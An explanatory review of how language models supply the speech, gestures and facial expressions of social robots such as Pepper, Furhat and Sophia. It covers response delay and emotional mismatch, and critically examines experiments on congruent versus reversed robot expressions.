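# Language models as the voice of physical robots: prompts, gestures and emotional mismatch

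## How a robot turns text into speech and movement

A social robot is a machine that interacts with people by talking and moving. It might greet visitors, tell stories to children or keep an older person company. For a long time, programmers wrote its lines in advance. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, came with a tool for scripted conversations and a speech recogniser that recognised only predefined phrases, so in *Does ChatGPT and Whisper Make Humanoid Robots More Relatable?*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) set out to replace both. Since 2023, many developers have similarly replaced the script with a large language model, a system trained on text, and often on audio and images, that can reply to almost anything a person says.

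A reply is only words, so something also has to decide how the robot's voice sounds and how its head, and any arms or movable face, should move as it speaks. Sometimes the language model decides this, and sometimes separate software does. When the words, voice and movements don't match, a robot can apologize while grinning.

Most of these robots work as a chain of six parts. A microphone records the person, and speech recognition turns the recording into text. The language model returns a text reply, which speech synthesis turns into a voice. Behaviour selection, the software that picks the gesture or facial expression, usually works from the same reply, and the motors carry out its choice. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 86 studies, found that speech-to-text input with text-to-speech output was the predominant arrangement for voice. Much of the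 emotion is lost because each part passes on only what the next one can accept.

### From sound to text

A robot's microphone sits close to many motors, so the Microsoft chat robot in *GPT Models Meet Robotic Applications* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2023), the main example below, first filters out its own noise. Software then has to judge when the person has finished speaking, a step called endpointing. The storytelling robot in *ELLA* (2026), built for children of about four to six, waits up to ten seconds for a child to start speaking. It ends the child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after half a second if a detector judges the sentence complete. When ten families kept the robot at home for eight days, it still sometimes talked over a child or answered too late to keep the conversation going.

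Chen and colleagues found that Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser they used, could transcribe a silent recording as "Thank you." They added a voice detector to screen out such recordings so that the language model would not reply to words nobody had said.

The speech recogniser outputs a line of text, which no longer carries the speaker's tone. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that because only text passes between the parts, emotion, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, measured the loss on simulated phone calls. The recogniser Whisper omitted the second voice from 35 of the 36 calls that had one, and 11 of 13 background sounds. In 150 calls whose meaning depended on who was speaking or how, it kept none of the added fillers or repetitions. Those were calls to automated phone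 agents, but a robot that relies on a transcript loses the same information.

A live voice model takes in and produces audio directly, without a transcript, so it has access to the speaker's tone, but so far it doesn't reliably take tone into account in its replies. Mangla kept the words of each call fixed, changed only the sound, and checked whether the system's action changed as the rules of the relevant trade required. Of 23 audio-capable systems that could take the test, 11 responded to the sound more than a words-only pipeline did. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) suggests one reason. The models it examined encode speaking style strongly at the input stage but often don't use it in the answer.

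### What the language model receives and returns

Besides the transcript, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, set before the conversation, on its role, limits and output format. The prompt usually also gives the model a persona, a character to play. Wake and colleagues named theirs MSRAbot and told it that it had a small robot body which "makes lively gestures in response to your speech". They also told it to keep every sentence under twelve words. In this system, the persona affects only the wording. The model does not choose the gestures, and the pipeline gives it no information about which one the robot performed.

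In other designs, the model produces more than text. For each short utterance, ELLA's model returns the words, a facial expression with an intensity, and a gesture with rough timing. A model can also issue a function call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. The call might name a movement for a robot to play, just as it might cancel an appointment in a phone system.

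Designers therefore have three main ways to get movement out of a model:

- The model chooses a label or tag along with the text, such as "happy" or "wave", and other software looks up the matching movement, which is how one system sets the face of the robot head Furhat.
- The model generates joint commands, writing out the motor angles and timings itself, as another has done for Pepper.
- The model makes function calls that start recorded movements, as a live voice model does on the small desktop robot Reachy Mini.

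### A worked case: the Microsoft chat robot

The 2023 Microsoft system resembles a simple version of the label method, except that a separate program does the labelling. The finished reply goes to two modules in parallel. One turns it into speech. The other, the gesture engine, estimates which of several dozen everyday concepts the reply expresses, using a classifier that the team trained on conversational phrases labelled by concept. It then picks a gesture for that concept from a gesture library, a fixed set of movements made in advance, choosing at random if there are several. The engine adjusts the gesture's length to match the synthesised speech, so the robot talks and moves at the same time. Movements made along with speech are called co-speech gestures.

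The gesture library comes from an earlier paper, *Design of Conversational Humanoid Robots based on Hardware Independent Gesturegeneration* (Ikeuchi, Baumert and colleagues, 2019). Volunteers acted out 230 conversations from an English textbook in front of a depth camera, and software converted each recording into Labanotation, a system for writing down dance. Each converted recording is a grid with one row per moment and five columns, for the head and the upper and lower halves of each arm. Every cell holds one of 28 directions. To compare two gestures, the software adds up the angles between the directions in matching cells. Grouping the gestures by that total gave 32 clusters, and the researchers named the concept behind each one by hand. Because the notation doesn't specify motors, the same library works on different robots once each has its own converter.

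The 2019 engine used rules to choose gestures. It looked first for pointing words such as "this" or "there", then for question words, then for the concept whose typical words were closest in meaning to the sentence. If nothing was close enough, the robot made a "beat", a rhythmic hand movement with no meaning of its own. The engine also made random choices, because audiences had found exact repeats unnatural.

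This method needs few resources and can handle any reply, but it is crude. The gesture engine works from the robot's reply, so it can respond to the user's mood only if the reply reflects it. It also assigns a single concept to each reply, even one that begins with sympathy and ends with a joke. Wake and colleagues report no trial with users, so it is unclear how well the gestures suited the words.

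Tags inside the text give finer control. Lim, Sa and colleagues (2023), in *A Sign Language Recognition System with Pepper, Lightweight-Transformer, and LLM*, put descriptions of Pepper's recorded gestures into the prompt, including each gesture's duration and the body parts it uses, and asked the model to tag the phrases where each gesture belonged. In their example, the tag for a skyward gesture surrounds an invitation to look at the sky. The 430 recordings last from half a second to 24 seconds, with a mean of about four seconds, so a gesture attached to a single word can easily outlast it.

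### From a chosen movement to motors

A designer can specify a robot's facial expressions using the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system breaks expressions down into numbered facial muscle movements called action units. For example, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 4 lowers the brows. The designer can list the units that make up an expression and let the robot's software find the closest match its motors can produce.

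The software can choose the right emotion, but the closest expression the robot can make may look like a different one. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to name the expressions of a robot face with 29 motorised movements. Even when the researchers had posed the face by hand, viewers named only 90.5% of the expressions correctly, and they tended to confuse fear with surprise and sadness with disgust.

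A robot has joint limits, the furthest angles to which each joint can safely turn, as well as limits on speed. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Render, Act*, kept every joint of a G1 humanoid at least 0.05 radians (about three degrees) inside its range and capped velocity at 7 radians per second. They repaired gestures that broke these rules by shrinking, smoothing or slowing them. Making a movement take twice as long halves its velocity and cuts its acceleration to a quarter, but an excited wave slowed this much may no longer look excited.

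A small library of approved poses avoids much of this. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, gave the humanoid robot Sophia 37 of them. Twenty participants rated the resulting gestures 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.4 for motion from a model of human movement, clipped to fit Sophia's joints. Ratings rose as the library grew from 8 poses to 37 but barely changed at 45.

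### Response delay

Sophia started its reply 5.2 seconds after the person stopped speaking, even with each part of the system starting work before the previous one had finished. When the system instead generated the reply's audio and then its facial animation, the delay grew to 13.9 seconds, of which generating the audio and animation took 10.6. The motors account for almost none of the delay. *RoboGesture* (2026) likewise attributes most of the delay on another humanoid to speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis.

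People read meaning into a delay before a reply. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports, from earlier research, that a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds can come across as a negative answer. An early version of ELLA took about ten seconds to reply, and children talked over it or lost interest. One remedy is to fill the pause, as Chen and colleagues did by having Pepper make thinking movements while the model generated its reply. *Wait for It* (2026) cites a study in which gestures and spoken fillers made delays of up to 6.5 seconds easier to bear than machine-like signals did. However, the software starts a filler before the reply exists, so it cannot match the filler to what the robot is about to say.

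### Three forms of emotional mismatch

A channel is any means by which a robot communicates, such as words, tone of voice, face, gaze or body. An expression is congruent when its emotion matches the words. Emotional mismatch includes a lack of congruence, as well as any displayed emotion that does not fit the listener's state or what the robot can feel or do.

An invented example shows all three problems at once. A woman says through tears, "Well, Biscuit's home from the vet," meaning the dog's ashes. The transcript contains her words but not her tears, and the robot replies, "That's wonderful, I've missed him so much, and I'll take him for a walk tomorrow!" The robot stands on a shelf and has no legs, and its face still has the sad expression from its previous reply.

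The mismatch here is accidental: the robot's face looks sad while its words are cheerful. The studies in *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026) created such clashes deliberately, to make a virtual human seem to leak or soften a feeling.

A robot that responds to a bereavement with delight is mismatched with the listener's emotional state. Beaming as it spoke would match its expression to its words, but would make the mismatch with the listener worse. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) observes that most work on emotional robots either recognises the user's emotion or generates the robot's expressions, and presents a system meant to connect the two.

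The robot's talk of missing someone and of the walk does not match what it can feel or do, because nobody built it to miss anything and it cannot leave the shelf. Simulated empathy means words and behaviour that look like concern, whether or not anything is felt. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* stresses openness about a robot's limits, above all with vulnerable people, so that they do not expect what it cannot give.

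### Why words, voice and motion come apart

The main cause is that separate components often produce the words, the voice and the motion, at different times and from different information. Sophia's facial movements come from the audio of the synthesised speech, while its gestures come from the text of the reply. In the Microsoft robot, voice and gesture both start from the text, and the gesture uses nothing from the voice except its length. Where a robot could not synchronise the two, Ikeuchi and colleagues let speech and motors run "open loop", each without feedback from the other.

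Timing adds to the problem. Software can animate a face frame by frame as audio arrives, but an arm gesture is a whole action that needs a beginning, an end and a way back to rest. When Jiang and colleagues timed their humanoid over twelve replies, on average its face started moving 38 milliseconds after the voice began, and its body started moving two-thirds of a second before the voice.

Liu and colleagues note that in many systems, software labels the emotion of a reply only after the model has finished it, and assigns one label to the whole reply even if it opens with sympathy and closes with encouragement. With two such methods running on the robot's small onboard computer, the first facial movement came after 10 to 26 seconds.

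Their alternative replaces the label with two scales. For pleasantness, they averaged the language model's internal vectors for fifty words that people rate as very pleasant, did the same for fifty very unpleasant words, and used the line between the two averages as the scale. They built a scale of arousal, from calm to agitated, in the same way. Each fragment of text the model generates gets a position on both scales, and software blends seven posed expressions to match. The face first moved after 0.96 seconds. When the intended pleasantness shifted within a reply, the face moved in the matching direction 87.5% of the time, compared with roughly chance when a single label was held.

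That last comparison is biased toward Liu and colleagues' method, since they scored every system against the commands their own had sent. Their test with viewers is better evidence. Twenty people read sentences in which the emotion changes and watched silent videos of the face. They preferred the moving version in 83.5% of trials and a fixed expression in 5%. Liu and colleagues have not yet synchronized the method with audible speech. It also immediately shows whatever emotion the reply carries, whereas a person would often soften or hold back the expression. They plan to add a stage that can delay or suppress it.

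## Furhat: a language model picks the robot's facial expression

Furhat is a robot head that projects an animated face from inside onto a face-shaped mask, so its face needs no motors. A motorised neck lets the head turn and nod. Its maker, the Swedish company Furhat Robotics, supplies ready-made expressions, so it is easy to try the label method on Furhat. In this method, the language model outputs the name of an emotion and other software looks up the matching face.

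*FurChat* (Cherakara, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a robot receptionist for the National Robotarium, a research centre on the Heriot-Watt University campus in Edinburgh. A classifier works out the topic of each visitor's question. To reduce invented answers, software responds to questions about the centre by fetching the relevant passage from a database that the team copied from the centre's website. A single prompt then combines a line saying this is a conversation with a robot receptionist, the robot's personality, the fetched facts, the last few exchanges, and the format for the answer, with sample emoticons.

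GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, returned an emoticon with each reply. The emoticon was supposed to suit both the visitor's feelings and the social norms of the situation, such as a happy face for a joke or a sad one for bad news. The robot's software checked the emoticon against a list of conditions and played the matching expression while Furhat spoke. This is efficient because one request produces both the reply and the emoticon. The model also chooses the emoticon with all the information it had when writing the reply.

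Cherakara and colleagues presented FurChat as a demonstration and did not test it with users. In the sample conversation they published, Furhat smiles five times, nods twice and winks before the punchline of a joke. No one in the conversation is upset, so it doesn't show what Furhat does when a smile would be inappropriate.

### A prompt that returns a single number

Later that year, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*. They used the same version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, but their software asked it to choose the emotion in a separate request, sent after the robot had spoken.

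The request adapts a standard exercise in language processing called emotion recognition in conversation, in which a classifier labels the emotion of each line in a dialogue. Here the classifier sees only what people have said so far, and its label for the robot's latest line becomes the robot's face. The prompt works like this:

1. The opening sentences identify the task as emotion classification and explain that the dialogue is between a human and a robot, with the robot's emotion in brackets.
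2. A list gives six options: Happy (1), Sad (2), Fear (3), Anger (4), Surprise (5) and Neutral (6). The model must answer with the number only.
3. The software pastes in the last two turns, one from the person and one from the robot. Earlier work with GPT-3 had found three turns best, but in mock sessions two gave the most fitting faces.
4. The last line begins a new turn for the robot and opens a bracket. A model that continues text will fill the bracket with a number.

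Three settings keep the answer short and repeatable. The output limit is one token, the word or piece of a word that a model generates in a single step, because each extra token adds to the wait. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token, is 0, so the same two turns should always produce the same facial expression. The model stops generating when it reaches a closing bracket.

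If a participant says that a picture looks really cool, and the robot calls it a beautiful painting and an amazing sight, a sensible completion is 1, which makes Furhat smile. If the participant and the robot are only deciding where to put a picture on the screen, the model can return 6, even when the picture is sad. The software sent the model a request whenever the participant asked for the robot's opinion of the pictures or the robot asked for the participant's.

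Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that with only two turns of history, the robot cannot build up a mood over a conversation. The digit also does not indicate intensity, and the list does not include sympathy or embarrassment. The model misses the speaker's tone because it works from a transcript.

### From the number to the face

Each number except 6 stands for a fixed set of action units, or facial muscle movements. The software translates those units into settings for Furhat's animated face.

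| Number | Emotion | Action units | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy | 6, 12 | Cheeks rise, lip corners pull up |
| 2 | Sad | 1, 4, 15 | Inner brows rise, brows draw together, lip corners drop |
| 3 | Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Brows rise and draw together, upper lids lift |
| 4 | Anger | 4, 5, 7, 24 | Brows lower, upper lids lift, lids tighten, lips press together |
| 5 | Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Brows rise, upper lids lift, jaw drops |
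| 6 | Neutral | none | No expression |

Fear and surprise share three of their four units, and viewers of the face built by Liu and colleagues confused the same pair.

Mishra and colleagues set every unit to its maximum because earlier research had suggested that people need an exaggerated expression on a robot to see it as equally intense as a human one. They also delayed the robot's next line by about a second and showed the expression during the pause. This gave GPT-3.5 time to answer and kept the expression from interfering with speech. They acknowledge that pausing speech to show an expression may be unnatural.

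### The sorting game

To give people something emotional to discuss, the team sat each participant opposite a Furhat with a touchscreen between them. The screen showed five pictures, one each for happiness or amusement, anger, sadness, fear, and awe or surprise. The participant had to put them in order from least to most positive while talking the choices over with the robot. Three such sets made a game, and everyone played three games:

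- In the congruent game, Furhat showed the emotion GPT-3.5 had chosen.
- In the neutral game, its face stayed blank.
- In the incongruent game, the software reversed the emotion, so a sad, fearful or angry label produced a happy face, and a happy or surprised label produced a sad one.

Voice, character and other behaviour stayed the same. "Congruent" here means the facial expression matched GPT-3.5's label. When the label was wrong, the congruent robot showed the wrong expression, and the reversed robot may by chance have shown a better one.

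The experiment was set up to draw attention to Furhat's face. The pictures turned translucent whenever the robot discussed them, so that people would look up, and the experimenter had told participants to observe the robot and not worry about the score. The analysis covers 43 of the 47 people recruited in Nijmegen and Stockholm. It excludes one person who was 65, over the study's age limit of 60, and three who had kept their eyes on the touchscreen and noticed no facial behaviour. Leaving out those three makes sense if the question is how people react to expressions they see, but it means the results overstate the effect the faces would have in ordinary use, where some people won't be looking.

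After each game, participants answered twelve questions on a nine-point scale, four each on positive impression, human-likeness and emotion perception. The first set covered matters such as enjoyment and comfort, and the second covered the robot's face and behaviour. The emotion perception questions were about whether the robot understood what it and the participant were talking about, could share the participant's feelings, and "felt emotions". Despite the name, a high emotion perception score shows that people credited the robot with understanding and feeling, not that they recognised its expressions correctly.

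The sorting score was the number of pictures in the "correct" position, from 0 to 5. The correct order came from an online survey of 21 other people, so a good score means agreeing with that group's taste.

### What the faces changed

The table gives the size of each difference in points, found by multiplying the reported test statistic by its standard error, with the p-value after it. (One published standard error is inconsistent with its neighbours, hence the range in the second row.)

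| Measure | Congruent above blank | Congruent above reversed | Blank above reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive impression (1 to 9) | 0.3, p = 0.305 | 1.0, p < 0.001 | 0.7, p = 0.004 |
| Emotion perception (1 to 9) | 1.0, p < 0.001 | 1.2 to 1.3, p < 0.001 | 0.3, p = 0.36 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 9) | 0.6, p = 0.016 | 1.1, p < 0.001 | 0.5, p = 0.048 |
| Sorting score (0 to 5) | 0.6, p < 0.001 | 0.8, p < 0.001 | 0.3, p = 0.266 |

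The robot scored better on every measure when its facial expressions were congruent than when they were reversed. It moved its face about as much in both conditions, so people were responding to whether the expression fitted, not just to movement.

The congruent robot had a smaller advantage over the blank-faced robot than over the reversed one. It seemed more human and more understanding than the blank-faced robot, but people did not detectably enjoy the conversation more. When the experimenter asked which game they had liked best, 23 chose the congruent one, 15 the blank one and 3 the reversed one, and 2 could not decide. If people liked the congruent and blank robots equally, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 15 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Accounts of the experiment often leave out this weaker result. Dolan (2024), in the news report *Emotionally expressive ChatGPT-powered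 AI robots enhance human collaboration, study finds*, writes that participants rated the experience more positively with congruent faces than with no expressions.

The robot with reversed expressions did worse than the one with a blank face on two of the four measures. It left a worse impression and looked less human, though only just by the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment found no clear difference between the two on emotion perception or the sorting score. Mishra and colleagues write in their discussion that the questionnaire showed no significant difference between the blank and reversed robots, which contradicts two of their three questionnaire results.

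They take the higher sorting scores as a sign that fitting expressions help people engage with a task. A simpler explanation is that a congruent face may have worked as a hint, since a robot that looks sad while talking about a picture reveals roughly where the picture belongs. If so, a reversed face should have misled people and lowered their scores below those for the blank robot. The average was slightly lower, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

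It is also unclear how well GPT-3.5 chose emotions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that it predicted them reliably, largely because people liked the results. Their only direct check was to compare its label with the emotion that the earlier survey had assigned to the picture being discussed. The two agreed most often for surprise, at 65%, and least often for anger, at 41%, and the model answered Neutral about 17.6% of the time. But GPT-3.5 never saw the pictures, and people can talk cheerfully about an angry one, so these figures don't measure its accuracy. A better check would have had human judges read the same two turns and pick from the same six emotions.

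### How far the statistics hold up

The main analysis reports 513 error degrees of freedom for each group of questions. This number is roughly the count of independent pieces of evidence behind a result. Forty-three people answered four questions after each of three games, which gives 516 ratings, and subtracting the three averages being compared leaves 513. So the analysis of variance treated every rating as if it came from a different person. A repeated-measures analysis using one average per person per game would have had 84 error degrees of freedom.

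This mistake can exaggerate an effect or hide one. Someone who enjoyed a game will tend to give high marks on all four questions about it, so counting those answers as four separate pieces of evidence makes the result look stronger than it is. But some people give high marks to everything, and an analysis that ignores who gave which rating leaves those personal differences in as noise, which can hide a real effect. The published figures don't show which error is larger. The large gaps between congruent and reversed faces would probably survive a proper analysis, but the human-likeness result, at p = 0.048, is too close to the 0.05 threshold to rely on. The p = 0.305 result also doesn't prove that congruent and blank faces are equally pleasant.

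Mishra and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, which can allow for habitually generous raters and for questions that attract high marks. In this analysis, the congruent robot scored about 0.6 points higher than the blank one and 1.1 higher than the reversed one, and the blank robot scored half a point higher than the reversed one (all p < 0.001). The analysis deals with a good part of the problem and is the study's best evidence that the order of the three robots is real.

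The model only partly repairs the analysis. Because it pools all twelve questions, it cannot support the claim that congruent faces made a better impression than blank ones. As described, it accounts for how generously each person rates overall, but not for how each person reacts to each type of face. If a participant disliked the blank robot for a personal reason, all twelve ratings for that game would drop together, and the model would still treat them as largely separate evidence. The model also doesn't cover the sorting scores. The analysis of those implies 451 scores, but 43 people sorting nine sets of pictures would produce 387, and even all 47 recruits would have produced only 423.

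The order of the games is another weakness. Mishra and colleagues used three sequences, so that each robot came first, second and third equally often. But when the congruent robot wasn't first, it always came straight after the reversed one, which people liked least, and when the blank robot wasn't first, it always came straight after the congruent one. The contrast could have made the congruent robot seem better and the blank one duller. The congruent robot got the highest average rating in all three sequences, but in the mixed model the ratings depended partly on the order.

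They also depended on the participant's gender, or perhaps on the city. Seventeen of the 22 people in Nijmegen were women and 14 of the 21 in Stockholm were men, so the study can't separate the two. Mishra and one co-author disclosed in the paper that they worked for Furhat Robotics.

### A smile taken for hidden sadness

One participant watched the reversed robot smile as it discussed a sad picture and thought the robot was so sad "that it was covering it by smiling. I do the same". Dolan reports, from an interview with Mishra, that another participant took a misplaced smile for sarcasm.

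People attributed a motive to the robot when software had flipped a label. Some researchers think that people see such feelings as belonging to a character the robot plays, and the studies in *When Words and Bodies Disagree* try to use such clashes deliberately. If a robot uses a label system, users may not report a wrong expression as a fault. They may instead decide that the robot is being brave or mocking them, and apparent mockery could do more damage than an obvious malfunction.

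Kirjavainen, Nieto Agraz and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different robot and a more routine task in *Exploring Perceptions of Robot Facial Expressions in Service Interactions*. Twenty-eight people went through a simulated ticket purchase with Ameca, a humanoid with a movable face. Appropriate expressions improved the practical side of the exchange. Inappropriate ones sometimes confused people but could also engage them more deeply. That extra engagement is hard to count as a benefit, because a robot that makes inappropriate expressions is still worse at selling tickets.

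### The wait for a label

Ameca could show an expression only after it had finished its lip-synced speech, and participants said that this made the conversation feel unnatural. Mishra and colleagues had deliberately designed their robot to follow the same order. Their one-second pause was long enough for a typical answer from GPT-3.5, but some answers took 2 to 4 seconds or more, a delay that may make the expression appear during the robot's next remark. Occasionally an overloaded server returned nothing.

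They expected faster models to make the pause unnecessary. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reran the original Mishra prompt on their own robot, with the newer GPT-4o-mini picking the label. The first expression still took 10.2 seconds on average, because the robot's own computer had to finish writing the reply first. A faster classifier doesn't help much if it has to wait for the rest of the system. In their test with viewers, people chose even a face playing the right movements in scrambled order (11.5% of trials) more often than a single held expression.

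*Fluid-Xpress* (Kang, Alitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast loop to produce the robot's first reaction while the language model works on the words. The loop reads the person's face through a camera about once a second and moves the robot's face at once. The robot mirrors a positive expression, answers a negative one with a supportive look and tries to calm someone who is agitated. Because the loop responds to the person, it does not depend on what the robot will say.

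The system also checks for people hiding their feelings, and prompts the model to ask about it if their words are much more positive than their face. When one participant said "I'm fine, really" while looking sad, the robot replied that she seemed a bit down and offered to talk about it. This partly corrects a text-only classifier's failure to detect emotion that isn't in the words, but the robot risks contradicting someone who really is fine. In the pilot, eight female students noticed the robot adjusting to them and rated it more empathetic than a version without the fast loop. That sample is too small to support much more than running a larger trial.

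### Describing a face instead of naming it

Kang and colleagues extended *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025), which had already dropped the fixed list of emotions and instead had GPT-4 write the animation for each expression from scratch. For a story, GPT-4 does this in three requests. It first splits the text wherever the mood shifts. It then describes in words how the robot's eyes, eyelids and mouth should look in each part, taking the earlier expressions into account. Finally, it turns the description into code for an animated face with 28 adjustable features.

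The language model generated 245 different faces for twelve children's stories, far more variety than six labels allow, and all of the code ran. But a 500-word story took about seven minutes to prepare, so the expressions had to be ready before the robot began to speak.

Fifteen adults each heard three of the stories. On average, they judged that the face suited the story about 72% of the time, with individual answers as low as 20%. One complained that the robot "didn't look *that* scared" at a point where it should have been a little scared. Two could not make sense of the shifting shapes and colours. Antony and colleagues did not show the same stories with a simple labelled face, so it is unclear how much the extra variety helped.

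### Gesture heads: labels from inside the model

GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, and a robot can get a label without sending the conversation to a distant server. In *Simultaneous text and gesture generation for social robots with small language models*, Galatolo and Winkle (2025) of Uppsala University looked for a method that a robot could run on its own hardware. They had in mind places such as hospitals, where privacy law restricts what data may leave the building. They tested the method on Furhat for facial expressions and on Pepper for arm and body movements.

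The first approach was ordinary prompting. The prompt described the robot, listed its gestures and gave a few examples, and the model wrote gesture names and intensities into its reply between special markers. A large model, Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got this right nearly every time. Models small enough for a robot often misspelled gestures, invented new ones or gave impossible intensities, none of which the robot can play.

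Asking the models to reason first did not reliably reduce invalid gestures. For example, when told that someone felt really down, the model would write its reply, split it into segments, decide what a sympathetic face would do during each one (lower the brows gently, frown slightly), and then convert that into Furhat's commands. On Furhat, this raised the share of invalid gestures at every model size. On Pepper, it lowered the share for the three smaller models, though a third to a half of their gestures were still invalid. Reasoning first also took 6.6 times as long as writing plain text.

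The alternative takes the label from an earlier stage. As a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which sums up the text so far. Its final layer, the language head, turns that list into the next word. Galatolo and Winkle attached a second, much smaller network, which they call a gesture head. It reads the same hidden states and picks from the robot's available gestures, so it can't select one the robot doesn't have, though it can still choose a poor one. The words and the gesture are produced in parallel, without an extra prompt or a second request.

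Training the head takes about five minutes on consumer hardware. The language model first produces the training examples by the slow step-by-step method, and the head learns to reach the same gestures directly from the hidden states. The language model does not change. In half of the examples, the researchers replaced the correct gestures in the text with random ones, some of them invented, so that the head would learn to recover the right gesture from a faulty reply. The head can therefore also correct gestures that the model has written out, but this requires the long prompt again.

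Each robot needs its own head because each has its own gestures. The head adds far less than 0.01% to the model's parameters. Used alone, it increased reply time by 2% and memory use by half, while prompting the model to write out gestures more than tripled reply time. On a computer small enough to fit inside a robot, the 8-billion-parameter model with a gesture head produced about 5.5 tokens a second, almost the same as without one.

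| Model size (parameters) | Furhat: invalid gestures, prompting | Furhat: match with reference, prompting / head | Pepper: invalid gestures, prompting | Pepper: match with reference, prompting / head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 3% | 31% / 32% | 2% | 25% / 69% |
| 8 billion | 27% | 32% / 50% | 62% | 21% / 71% |
| 3 billion | 29% | 20% / 46% | 36% | 19% / 70% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 14% / 45% | 55% | 13% / 66% |

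The 70-billion-parameter model picked the reference gestures by step-by-step reasoning, so a match means that the head picked the same gesture as a bigger model. No person judged whether either choice suited the words. By this measure, the gains for small models look large, particularly on Pepper, where even the smallest matched the reference about two times in three. But the comparison favours the heads, because they were trained to imitate this kind of step-by-step answer and the prompted models were not. The tests do show that a small model can supply playable labels with almost no loss of speed, which is still useful.

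Galatolo and Winkle then ran the method on both robots and judged the results themselves. Pepper's arm movements went well with its speech, but Furhat looked strange when it smiled while speaking, because both use the mouth. Mishra and colleagues had avoided this problem by pausing Furhat's speech for a second.

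## Pepper: a language model writes the joint commands

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write both Pepper's words and the gestures that accompany them, composing each gesture from scratch as a series of commands to single joints. Pepper was therefore not limited to gestures a designer had already defined, unlike Furhat, which picks its expression from a fixed set of labels. The first gestures were stiff and unnatural, so the team had 250 people rate the gestures over five rounds and used the ratings to improve them.

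The idea of having a language model write joint commands goes back to the first months of GPT-4. *From Text to Motion* (2023) describes using GPT-4 to move a humanoid robot called Alter3. In a test with 107 people, nine of its movements scored higher than random ones, which are a weak baseline.

### One function per joint

Lee and colleagues wrote a library of small functions for Pepper, each of which moves one joint. RShoulderPitch, for example, swings the right arm forward and back. Each function takes a target angle in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), a speed, and a delay before the next command. A gesture is a list of these function calls, which the model can combine in any way.

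The system prompt contains the whole library, with a description of each function and each joint's limits and current angle. It also sets the persona with the line "You are Pepper, an assistive social robot" and instructions to use simple words and "stay positive and patient". Because the robot will run the output as code, a block headed "STRICT OUTPUT RULES" bans imports and comments and fixes the order of the values in every call.

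Lee and colleagues set the model's temperature to 1.5 to vary its gestures, because several gestures can suit the same sentence. Mishra and colleagues had used 0 for Furhat, and other systems that write robot movements also use values close to 0. A high temperature makes malformed commands more likely, which is one reason for the strict rules. The team does not report how often the model broke them.

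### A constructed example

The sequence below is an invented example and does not come from the study. Pepper stands upright with its arms at its sides and says, "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong room number." Speed is given as a fraction of the joint's maximum.

| Step | Joint | Target (radians) | Speed | Delay | Intended movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HipPitch | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 s | Upper body leans forward about 9 degrees |
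| 2 | HeadPitch | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.6 s | Head bows about 17 degrees |
| 3 | RShoulderPitch | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.1 s | Right arm swings slightly forward |
| 4 | RElbowRoll | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.8 s | Right elbow bends and lifts the forearm |
| 5 | HeadPitch | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.1 s | Head comes back up |
| 6 | HipPitch | 0.00 | 0.2 | none | Upper body straightens |

Every angle is within the limits in *joints juliette*, the documentation's table of Pepper's joints. The head, for instance, can tilt down by 0.64 radians. But some limits depend on the position of another joint. If Pepper had turned its head about 91 degrees to look at someone beside it, the head could tilt down only 0.24 radians before hitting the casing or tablet, and step 2 would tilt it too far.

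Step 4 has a similar problem. RElbowYaw, a joint that twists the arm, determines which way the forearm moves. At about 1.5 radians the elbow bends forward, as intended, but at zero the same command would swing the forearm sideways into Pepper's body. The model has to work this out from a list of numbers, without seeing the robot.

The model also has to estimate the timing of each movement. It writes the delays before the speech synthesiser has produced any sound, so the head may not go down on "sorry". People who watched the videos often commented on how well speech and movement lined up, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Pepper's built-in voice limited their control over this.

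### Turning ratings into training

For each round, the team recruited 50 new participants online in Australia, Britain and the United States. Participants first received documentation on Pepper's joints so they wouldn't ask for movements the robot couldn't make. Each then watched 20 short videos of Pepper speaking and gesturing, and rated every gesture from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. They could also leave a comment, such as "arms barely moved".

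GPT-4.1 also wrote the 50 phrases, ten each for greetings, encouragement, apologies, explanations and collaboration. The wording stayed the same throughout while the gestures changed. Each gesture received 20 evaluations, for a total of 1,000 per round.

After every round except the last, Lee and colleagues used the ratings to train the model with direct preference optimisation. This method takes a phrase and two gesture sequences and adjusts the model's parameters to make the sequence that people rated higher more likely relative to the other. Lee and colleagues call the whole process reinforcement learning, but the model learns from pairs of finished gestures, not by trial and error on Pepper.

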